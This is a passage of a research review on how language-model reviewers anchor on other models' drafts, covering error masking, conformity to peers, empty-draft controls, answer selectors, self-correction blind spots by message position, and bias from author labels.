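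One task was to merge number intervals that overlap or touch. The winning programs also merged intervals that don't touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). In each of two runs, over 90% of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Opus 4.8 gave one of them full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason. Gozel then had Opus 4.8 solve the task once, before any scoring, and compared each program with that solution. The number of high-scoring but faulty programs fell to zero in both runs.

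On a second task, reading durations written as text, the same change raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because Opus 4.8's own solution was wrong. The method no longer accepted programs because of the generator's mistakes, but it accepted any program that shared the judge's mistake. Even the success on the first task may have been partly luck, since Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. These counts are also weak evidence about ordinary reviews, because the search selected programs that the judge rated highly.

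A model can also abandon its independent answer if it can revise it later. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models answered questions alone, then read that several other models agreed on a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models abandoned their correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions with no options. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models changed a right answer to a wrong one 15.6% of the time when the other models' answers were mixed, and 62.9% of the time when all were wrong. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the rate of successful correction from 32.7% to 51.5%. The other models' messages in that experiment included no reasoning. A unanimous group probably influences a model more than a single solution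 does, but these results suggest that commit-first judging worked in Gozel's first task because the judge's solution stayed fixed, not just because it came first.

### Showing the reviewer both answers

In another call, Zhang and Shrestha showed each reviewer its own solo solution beside the generator's. They labelled the solutions only "Response A" and "Response B" in the prompt and tried both orders. They ran this test on mathematics and the academic questions.

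On questions that only the reviewer had solved, the final answer was now correct 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 42% in ordinary review. The reviewers could often recognise their correct answer as the better one when they saw it written out. This makes it more likely that they lost it in ordinary review because they never worked out their own solution once they had another to read, rather than because the generator's solution convinced them on its merits.

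However, reviewers who saw both solutions didn't reliably judge which was correct, and they also returned to their own wrong answers. On questions that only the generator had solved, the final answer was right 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 86% in ordinary review. On questions that exactly one of the two models had solved, seeing both solutions raised accuracy from 56% to about 75% for stronger reviewers, whose own answers were more often right, but lowered it from 71% to about 60% for weaker ones.

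### Choosing between two solo answers

If reading the generator's solution makes the reviewer get problems wrong that it would have solved alone, a developer could let both models answer separately and then pick one of the answers. Zhang and Shrestha built a selector to do this, a small statistical classifier that estimates the probability that each answer is right. Its inputs include the probability each model assigned to its own words, the length of the solutions and whether the answers agree. It returns the weaker model's answer only if that answer has the higher estimate.

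The compute for a call is measured as the model's number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word pieces) it reads and writes. The table compares each method with a single call to the stronger model.

| Method | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
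| Selector | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

The selector was 4.2 points more accurate than review when the stronger model reviewed and 2.7 points more accurate when the weaker one did, and it was not significantly less accurate in any pair. It was also cheaper, because neither model had to read the other's solution. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one. If it costs four times as much, the selector costs 89% as much as review by the stronger model and 98% as much as review by the weaker one.

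Still, the selector nearly doubles the cost of using the stronger model for a gain of 1.2 points, about 15% of the headroom. It must also be trained on questions with known answers, 1,000 for each pair of models in mathematics and on the academic questions. Choosing the answer whose words the model had rated more probable needs no training, but was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model. Zhang and Shrestha argue that developers need labelled questions anyway, to find out which model is stronger. That is fair for models of similar accuracy, but a few dozen questions would be enough to identify the stronger model when it is 40 points ahead.

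A separate judge model called JEV chose better than the selector. It read the question and both solutions, and its choices were 4.1 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. So reading another model's solution doesn't always impair a model's judgment, at least when it is choosing between two solutions it didn't write. JEV's makers do not publish the model, so part of the gain could come from JEV being able to solve many of the questions itself.

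### Reviewers that reason at length

In the main experiment, Zhang and Shrestha switched off thinking, the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can produce before they answer. A reviewer that thinks might work through the problem properly and rely less on the solution it has read. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, using the solutions other models had already written without thinking.

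With thinking on, Qwen3-8B solved 482 of the problems alone, up from 414. Reviewing still made it less accurate than working alone, by 2.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 3.0 points with Qwen3-32B's. Of the 270 problems that it had solved and Llama had not, it still got 252 right when reviewing. It gave Llama's answer on only 3 of the other 18, so it had almost stopped masking Llama's errors. Of the 64 problems that it had solved and Qwen3-32B had not, it got 21 wrong when reviewing, and it gave Qwen3-32B's answer on 14 of those.

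Zhang and Shrestha describe this as a reviewer that still follows a stronger generator but not a weaker one. But the reviewer, Qwen3-8B with thinking on, was more accurate than the Qwen3-32B generator it followed. It solved 96% of these problems, whereas Qwen3-32B without thinking had solved about 85% of the full set. Perhaps Qwen3-32B's mistakes were harder to notice than Llama's, as Zhou and colleagues found for strong generators in general.

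The thinking runs also used random sampling, so Qwen3-8B might have missed some of these questions on a second attempt even without reading another solution. That could explain the wrong answers that differed from Qwen3-32B's, but probably not the 14 that matched.

When both models in a pair used thinking, each solved 96% to 98% of the problems alone, and review changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reviewers kept their own right answer in only 24 of the 48 cases where the generator was wrong, but kept the generator's right answer in 47 of the 48 cases where they had been wrong alone. Anchoring persisted, but it had little effect on overall accuracy on problems this easy. Harder problems, on which thinking models still disagree, would be a better test.

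The main results also come mostly from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The only larger model, with 72 billion, appears in just one of the 48 pairs. The pairs reuse the same 12 models, but leaving out any one of them never changed whether an average gain was positive or negative. Zhang and Shrestha tested no closed commercial models. Cuadron and Gupta's code reviewers included some of the strongest closed models, but they gave only verdicts, which can't be compared with solo answers in the same way.

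### Small commercial models reviewing one another

In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) analysed records from four of the smaller models sold by Anthropic and OpenAI: Haiku-4-5, Haiku-5-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions alone and gave a short justification. The questions came from a set on which models often disagree. The other three models then each reviewed every answer, giving 24,000 reviews in total.

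Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 of the last 1,000 questions right alone, so there was no capability gap between them. But their results were very different when they reviewed answers from Haiku-5-5, which got 786 right and 214 wrong.

| Reviewer | Right alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 of 214 | 122 of 786 | 762 |
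| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 of 214 | 66 of 786 | 813 |

The two reviewers repaired almost the same number of errors. Their results differed because Haiku-4-5 broke 16% of the correct answers and GPT-5.4-mini broke 8%. Solo accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a developer who used it to choose between them could easily have picked the one that lowered the generator's accuracy. Bui and Mai found that choosing a procedure by its results after review, with the option of keeping the original answer, was 2.94 points more accurate on average than choosing by solo accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 4.37).

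Haiku-4-5 left 116 of the wrong answers unrepaired and GPT-5.4-mini left 121, more than half in each case. Bui and Mai don't report how many of these stayed the same and how many became a different wrong answer, so the masking rate could be anywhere up to 54% for Haiku-4-5 and 57% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Their results agree with Zhang and Shrestha's on the value of review. The best solo accuracy on these 1,000 questions was 80.3%. The best reviewer of Haiku-5-5's answers reached 81.3%. For GPT-5.4-mini's answers, even the best choice in hindsight reached only 80.7%. No reviewer improved on Haiku-4-5's answers. For GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest generator, the best reviewer reached 78.0%, so using a stronger model alone would have been better.

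Bui and Mai caution that their data can't isolate the effect of seeing another answer, because the models wrote their solo answers under a prompt for generators and reviewers saw a justification as well as an answer. Zhang and Shrestha's self-review control deals with this problem for their own models, but Bui and Mai had no equivalent. Bui and Mai also analysed existing records after the investigators had seen the overall results.

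### Claude and Codex reviewing each other's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the latter running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Both used a high reasoning setting. The tasks were 116 medium or hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the other model's program, and had to return a final program without running any code.

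| Generator | Alone | After Claude's review | After Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's solutions, accuracy was 18.1 points higher than Codex's alone but 1.7 points lower than Claude's alone. As in the mathematics pair, review closed most of the gap between the two models, which here was 19.8 points. The shortfall is only two tasks out of 116, so review may have been as accurate as Claude alone, but it cost about twice as much, at 44 cents per task compared with 23.

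Codex failed 33 tasks alone, and Claude's review repaired 26 of them. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of those 33 Claude solved alone, but it failed 10 tasks in total, so it solved at least 23 of them. Its review left 7 unrepaired, so it lost at most 7 of its own right answers and kept at least about 70%. Zhang and Shrestha's stronger reviewers kept 60% in pairs that were far apart in strength. Claude may have been less anchored than the smaller models, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

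Codex also repaired 21 of its 33 failures when it reviewed itself, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model. In one of the repairs that Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grading program from reading a solution. They don't report how many failures had this cause. If many did, Codex's solo accuracy understates its programming ability, and the gains from review overstate how well the reviewers find faulty reasoning.

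When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 of the 10 failures and broke 13 of the 106 correct programs. The net loss of 8.6 points was statistically significant, but only narrowly after correction for multiple comparisons. Codex changed programs it should have left alone, so anchoring doesn't explain this loss. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with a different data structure, and the new program failed. The prompt may have encouraged such changes, since it asked the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and to return either the original program or an improved one. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes anything, but they haven't tested this.

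## Experiments that change the draft a reviewer reads

In their self-review test, Zhang and Shrestha kept the reviewer and the prompt the same but replaced the draft with the reviewer's own solution. Other researchers have removed the draft's content, chosen a wrong draft, or reversed the draft's conclusion.

### Replacing the draft with an empty one

In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) measured accuracy in four conditions. The figures below are for one of their model pairs, in which Gemini 3 Flash reviewed GPT-4o-mini's answers to 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond.

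| Condition | What the answering model reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | The question | 33.3% |
| Review of the real draft | The question and the generator's draft | 87.4% |
| Reviewer alone | The question | 89.9% |
| Review of an empty draft | The question and a draft with no relevant content | 90.4% |

They split the gain from review into three parts:

gain = (reviewer alone − generator alone) + (empty draft − reviewer alone) + (real draft − empty draft)

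The first part is the re-solving effect, the difference between the two models when each works alone. The second is the scaffold effect, which comes from the review prompt and the format of the draft. The third is the content effect, which comes from what the generator wrote. For this pair, the gain was 54.0 percentage points: +56.6 from re-solving, +0.5 from scaffold and −3.0 from content (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Gemini seems to have corrected most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, but it got slightly more questions right without the draft. The content effect is only six questions, which could be due to chance.

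The three parts always add up to the gain, whatever the reviewer does with the draft. A large re-solving effect therefore shows that the reviewer could have produced the gain without the draft, but it doesn't show that the reviewer ignored the draft on any particular question.

For a multiple-choice question, the empty draft contains two generic sentences in place of reasons, followed by an arbitrary answer letter that is wrong about three-quarters of the time. A reviewer that followed the letter would do worse with the empty draft, which would make the real draft look more useful than it is. Gemini shows no sign of following the letter. For programming problems, the empty draft is a valid Python program or function that does nothing.

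### Results by task

Ning and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini as a reviewer of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and ran both pairs with the roles reversed. Besides GPQA, they used 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set written by experts, and 1,054 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the effects in percentage points. In the last column, the weaker model of each pair reviews the stronger one.

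| Task | Stronger model | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content | Content, roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 | +14.6 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 | +26.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5-mini | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Flash | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 | +12.0 |
| Programming | GPT-5-mini | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 | +3.2 |
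| Programming | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 | +25.1 |

The weaker model's drafts had no significant content effect on the multiple-choice questions in either pair, but they did significant harm on the programming problems in both pairs. When the weaker model reviewed, the stronger model's drafts helped significantly in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-5-mini's drafts for Humanity's Last Exam, only 18.0% of which were right.

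The scaffold effect in programming is surprisingly large. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% of the problems alone, but 87.0% when it reviewed an empty program that did nothing. Ning and colleagues suggest that a program-shaped draft leads the reviewer to complete the parts that handle input and output. Accuracy was still 86.4% when the draft's function had a generic name, so the name wasn't the reason. However, they don't report why the solo programs failed, so some of the gain may come from better formatting instead of better algorithms. After reading the weak drafts, GPT-5-mini solved 83.9% of the problems, which is well above its solo accuracy but below its accuracy with the empty program. The weak drafts would have looked very useful without that second comparison.

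Ning and colleagues attribute the harm in programming to anchoring. A draft program already contains choices about how to read the input and organise the code, and the reviewer tends to keep those choices and edit around them instead of starting again. In one of their examples, the reviewer kept the draft's fragile way of reading input, and the program failed. In the GPT-5-mini pair, the harm grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones.

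Their counts of individual outcomes support this explanation. Across both pairs, the generator wrote 1,275 faulty programs. Compared with the empty draft, reading these programs changed 191 of the reviewer's results from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right. Reading the 833 correct programs changed 12 each way. All of the net harm therefore came from faulty drafts. The counts record only whether each result was right, so they don't show how many of the new failures repeated the generator's mistake.

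### What a near-zero average can hide

A content effect near zero can mean that the draft changed nothing, or that its hints helped the reviewer on some questions and its mistakes misled the reviewer on about as many others. In the second case, masking still caused errors that the reviewer would have avoided alone.

The outcome counts show some of this cancellation. In the four multiple-choice comparisons with a stronger reviewer, 97 answers changed from wrong to right and 97 from right to wrong when the real draft replaced the empty one. With correct drafts, 25 answers became right and 8 became wrong. With wrong drafts, 72 became right and 89 became wrong. Many of these changes are probably random, because the reviewers generated each answer afresh. The reviewer's solo answers and its answers with an empty draft also differed in correctness on 166 questions, although neither condition included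 the generator's work.

The cancellation is much larger in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* by Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They had five reviewers write database queries and answer questions about texts. Each reviewer received the passages or database description it needed, along with another model's reasoning and answer. In the comparison condition, the prompt was the same except that "N/A" or a similar placeholder replaced the other model's draft.

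Reading a draft changed reviewers' accuracy by −0.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to +3.3. Yet of the 2,667 questions that reviewers could answer without a draft, they got 297 (11%) wrong after reading one. This error rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, at 32%.

Even these rates understate the effect of a wrong draft, because they include questions where the draft was right. For example, GPT-4o-mini got 58 database queries right without a draft, but got 12 of them (21%) wrong when given one. The draft was wrong for 17 of those 58 queries, and GPT-4o-mini got 11 of the 17 (65%) wrong.

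In 77 of 82 losses that Gong and colleagues examined, the reviewer's final answer matched the generator's wrong answer, so these were masked errors. A second pass alone doesn't explain them. In one test, GPT-4o-mini did the same two-step review with either the draft or a placeholder. On questions the generator got wrong, replacing the placeholder with the real draft changed 34 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right.

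A wrong draft can also contain useful work. Kimi K2.6 wrote 87 wrong drafts on a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and these drafts raised the reviewer's score by 10.5 points on average. The score fell by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that the reviewer could answer alone and rose by 19.1 points on the other 69. Kimi had often found the relevant facts before drawing the wrong conclusion, and the right answer appeared somewhere in its reasoning in 86% of the 22 drafts that helped. Part of the difference between the two groups of questions is inevitable, because an answer that is already right can't improve, but the results show that wrong drafts can raise average accuracy while causing masked errors.

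### Reversing the conclusion

Gong and colleagues tested whether reviewers follow a draft's conclusion by having another model rewrite drafts to reach the opposite conclusion. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about several passages, correcting a wrong conclusion raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 22.7 points, and corrupting a right one lowered it by 35.9. The rewriting also changed some of the reasoning, so they ran a narrower test that replaced only the final answer and at most one sentence.

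The narrower change still affected answers to questions about texts. In one set, GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 questions it had answered correctly, even though nearly all the reasoning accompanying the new conclusion supported the right answer. Kimi K2.6 did so on 3 of 49. On database queries, three reviewers together made this mistake once in 113 cases.

Sometimes the reviewer notices that the draft doesn't make sense but keeps its answer anyway. One question was which director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. The passages described Wang as a Hong Kong-born American and gave Richter's birthplace as Connecticut. Without a draft, DeepSeek V3.2 answered Richter. When given a draft with the answer Wang, it noted in its reasoning that the draft, after counting both men as from the US, "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It still answered Wang, "for consistency" with the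 draft.

Wang is also American, so the question is ambiguous, but DeepSeek gave consistency, not ambiguity, as its reason. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so the trace is weak evidence about the cause. The researchers collected 60 such traces from DeepSeek and Kimi, and in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence before adopting the wrong answer. They couldn't reliably count the traces in which the model identified the conflict, because the annotators didn't agree closely enough.

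Recording an answer before seeing the draft didn't protect Gong and colleagues' reviewers either, because they could still change their answers after reading it. Zhang and Shrestha's commit-first reviewers did keep their correct answers, but they could see the incorrect draft when they committed, so they had already answered correctly despite it.

### Reviews of drafts that are always wrong

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, avoided the cancellation by using only wrong drafts. They tested 11 models on mathematics, science, code and number puzzles. The drafts came from the three strongest open models on each task, and the researchers kept only questions that these models got right some of the time. The reviewers had to check the draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution.

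Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the competition mathematics problems, and some lost much more. Strong commercial models lost less. Across four sets of 10 to 21 problems each, GPT-5's results ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4. The open models also lost points on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for 132 GPQA questions, including a condition in which the prompt repeatedly labelled the draft incorrect.

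| Reviewer | Alone | With a wrong draft | With a wrong draft and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% |

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether the draft also affected the reasoning. In this game, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations where branches meet. The difference between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were structurally closer to it than the ones they wrote alone. This remained true when the researchers removed the sentence allowing reviewers to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

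### Warnings, verification and training

The warning removed most of the loss on GPQA for Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B, but only about half or less for the two GPT-OSS models. It may also have helped by ruling out an option, since a random guess is right 33% of the time instead of 25% when the reviewer knows that one of four options is wrong. On another multiple-choice set, five of six models did better with a wrong draft and a warning than alone. In the Game of 24, where ruling out one answer helps much less, Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the puzzles alone and 60.5% with the warning.

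A reviewer can also correctly reject a draft and still do worse than it would alone. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at reviews that had correctly judged the draft wrong. In those reviews, GPT-OSS-20B got 25.0% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 44.8% when it answered the same questions alone. Nemotron-32B got 66.0%, almost the same as its 66.5% alone. Nemotron's losses on GPQA therefore came mainly from failing to reject the draft, while GPT-OSS-20B also gave many wrong answers after rejecting it. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is hard to dismiss because the comparison favours the reviewers by leaving out the reviews in which they missed the error.

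More specific feedback may work better. When Gong and colleagues told reviewers which piece of evidence contradicted the draft, accuracy rose more than with a general warning that the draft might contain errors. A warning that pointed to a made-up error didn't help. In these experiments, the researchers had to know where the error was, which is usually what a developer wants the reviewer to find.

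Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after rejecting a draft. They built 40,000 examples with wrong drafts, in which the model finds the error and then solves the problem without referring to the draft. They built another 40,000 with correct drafts, in which the model confirms and reuses the answer. On four sets of competition problems, the training raised accuracy with a wrong draft by 1.9 to 23.1 points. The largest gain, from 17.5% to 40.6%, still left the model below its original solo accuracy of 51.9% on those problems.

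However, accuracy with a correct draft fell by 22 to 28 points, even though half of the training examples rewarded the model for reusing a correct draft. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.4 points with wrong drafts and fell by an average of 25.0 points with correct ones, so this training would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 73% of the drafts were wrong. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a correct final answer, raised accuracy with wrong drafts by 1.9 to 5.0 points.

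Cleaning up the draft first was more promising. In one procedure, the model planned its own approach before seeing the draft, then kept only the steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan. On GPQA, this brought Nemotron-32B to 68.5%, slightly above its solo accuracy, and GPT-OSS-20B to 43.7%. The procedure needs several extra model calls, and a developer who only wants the best answer could get a similar result from these models by leaving out the draft.

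### Whether peers mislead more easily than they correct

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, by Qu, Fu and Hu, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and gave them answers from six simulated peers. Compared with mixed peer answers, unanimous wrong answers hurt the models' performance more than unanimous right answers helped it.

The comparison with the mixed group exaggerates the difference. In that group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favoured the right answer. The final rates are closer, with 62.9% of right answers becoming wrong when all the peers were wrong and 51.5% of wrong answers becoming right when all the peers were right. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also probably harder, which makes correction more difficult.

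The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B mostly kept its own answer, abandoning 18.4% of its right answers and correcting 5.0% of its wrong ones. All the models except Qwen were easier to mislead than to correct.

Prompts that made the models more resistant to peers' wrong answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. Asking the models to reconsider after reading the peers' answers made them abandon fewer right answers when the peers were unanimously wrong (41.2%, down from 63.9%). But they also corrected fewer wrong answers when the peers were unanimously right (33.4%, down from 52.7%). *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* found a similar trade-off across the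 methods it compared.

### Why the measured losses differ

Ning and colleagues found almost no average effect of weak drafts on multiple-choice questions, while Zhang and Shrestha found that reviewers gave up many of their right answers. Ning and colleagues' outcome counts show that their reviewers lost fewer right answers. On 389 multiple-choice questions, the generator was wrong and the stronger reviewer, working alone, was right. That reviewer kept its right answer on 306 of these (79%) after reading the wrong draft, and on 321 (83%) with an empty draft. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers kept only 44% on the academic questions in their self-review test. The averages alone would not show this difference, because Zhang and Shrestha's stronger reviewers also ended only about 3 points below their solo accuracy.

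The form of the draft probably explains some of the difference. In the multiple-choice tests by Ning and colleagues, a draft was two short reasons and a letter, which gives the reviewer little reasoning to copy. GPT-5-mini kept 82 of 109 right answers after reading wrong drafts of this kind and 81 after reading empty ones. Wrong programs contain much more for a reviewer to reuse, and it kept 270 of 325 after reading those, compared with 299 after reading empty ones. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers read full solutions, as did the models that lost so much on GPQA in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. But the form of the draft can't be the whole explanation, because even bare answers from simulated peers misled some models.

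The studies also used different models. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are newer and stronger than most of Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers, which answered without long reasoning. Long reasoning alone doesn't prevent the losses, since the open models that Cheng and colleagues tested also used it and still showed losses. Cheng and colleagues tested the two commercial models only on mathematics, so their results don't show whether strong commercial models would also resist full wrong solutions to multiple-choice questions.

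The quality of the drafts and the choice of questions also matter. Cheng and colleagues used drafts containing the strongest open models' mistakes, on questions those models answered inconsistently. These mistakes are probably more convincing than GPT-4o-mini's, since Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' mistakes generally are. The reviewers were also less sure of the right answers. Ning and colleagues used every question in GPQA, about 90% of which Gemini 3 Flash could answer alone.

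The wording of the prompt probably matters less. Ning and colleagues asked the reviewer to identify errors and give its own best answer, whereas Zhang and Shrestha told it to keep the solution if it was correct. But removing that instruction didn't help Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers, and Cheng and colleagues found large losses even though they asked for a strict check. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would give GPT-5-mini full wrong solutions that a model of similar strength wrote for GPQA questions, and compare its answers with those it gives after reading two-reason versions of the same solutions.

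## Experiments that change who is said to have written the error

A solution's actual source is the model that wrote it, which determines the errors it contains. Its apparent source is the author that the reviewer's prompt implies. The prompt can imply an author through a label, such as "another assistant wrote this", or through the solution's position in the conversation, because chat models receive text in turns marked as the user's or their own. To isolate the effect of the apparent source, researchers keep the solution's text identical and change only the label or position. Any difference in the reviewer's response then can't come from the errors themselves.

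Cross-model refinement usually changes both who wrote the error and where it appears, because the reviewer reads another model's mistakes in a message instead of its own mistakes in an earlier turn. If the reviewer catches more errors than a model correcting itself mid-conversation, either change could be the reason.

### The same error in two positions

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. In one condition, the error was in a user's message and the model replied to it. In the other, the same error was placed in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. The three sets of errors consisted of 286 trivial errors (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 errors in grade-school word problems, and 448 errors in harder mathematics problems.

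Tsui measures the effect of position as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn / share corrected in a user's message)

If a model corrects 8 of 10 errors in a user's message but only 2 of the same 10 in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. The table shows the average share of errors corrected.

| Errors | In the model's own turn | In a user's message | In the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" |
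|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, even though the error was still in the model's own turn. The models could therefore often correct their own text but didn't start doing so without a prompt.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it leaves out errors that a model misses in both positions. In the revised version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of the word-problem errors in a user's message and 65.5% in its own turn, a blind spot of 33%. On the harder problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 38.2% of the errors in a user's message and 8.0% in its own turn, a blind spot of 79%. Moving the errors to a user's message raised both models' correction rates by about 30 percentage points, but Haiku still missed most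 of the errors in the harder problems.

Tsui also looked for the effect in the activations of two small models. The difference between a model's activations in the two conditions gives a direction, and moving the activations along it makes the model process its own turn more like a user's message. On the word problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while moving the same distance in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Position therefore affects correction. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way.

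Models may have this blind spot because their training data contains few examples of mistakes followed by corrections. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included such corrections, its blind spot fell by 76.0%. This ratio somewhat overstates the improvement, because the model also became worse at correcting errors in users' messages, with its correction rate on the word problems falling from 65.2% to 55.6%.

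Models that reason at length had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with long reasoning switched off and 89.4% with it on. The average blind spot of 64.5% therefore describes models that don't reason at length, which are no longer at the frontier.

### Thoughts, messages, tools and memory

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, compared more positions. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the reasoning of a model working on a problem. They kept only cases where the model continued for two turns without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, they also copied it word for word into a user's message, the output of a calculator tool, or a system message tagged as memory. A correction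 counted only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. The table shows six of them, with gains in percentage points.

| Model and task | Corrected in baseline | User's message | Tool output | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
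| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one position produced a significant gain, and the best gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 points. Memory was best or tied for best in seven of the ten, and a plain user message was in five. Tool output was less reliable. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only cases where the model had already failed to correct itself.

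The extra copy also repeats the claim and draws attention to it. To test whether this explained the gains, Chen and colleagues put the second copy inside Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts. The correction rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory message. Putting plain brackets around the copy gave 33.3%. A system message with a meaningless tag did no better than the brackets, at 30.0%, while one tagged "retrieved" gave 63.3%. For this model, much of the gain came from what the tag implied about the text.

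None of these changes significantly affected whether the final answer was right. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B reached the right answer on 76.7% of the problems and Llama-3.3-70B on 70.0%, usually without mentioning the false claim. With the memory message, Llama rejected the claim in 86.7% of cases but got only 56.7% of the final answers right, down from 70.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. A change of position can therefore make a model report an error without making its answers more accurate. Reporting the error still matters to anyone who reads the reasoning or needs a record of what went wrong.

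A model can also accept a false claim that appears outside its own response. In a separate test on arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a false claim from a memory message in 1 of 30 cases. This rose to 21 of 30 when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

### Stating the author without moving the text

Experiments with stated authors find a clear effect on ratings. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Each model had selected some of the sets itself, and the label said either "your own selection" or that another language model had made it. The researchers used every combination of actual and stated source:

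| Actual source | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points whether or not it was true. The actual source made no difference, which was expected because Chae and colleagues had paired sets that the model rated almost equally without labels. Model names also affected ratings in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where the label "Claude" raised them and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text.

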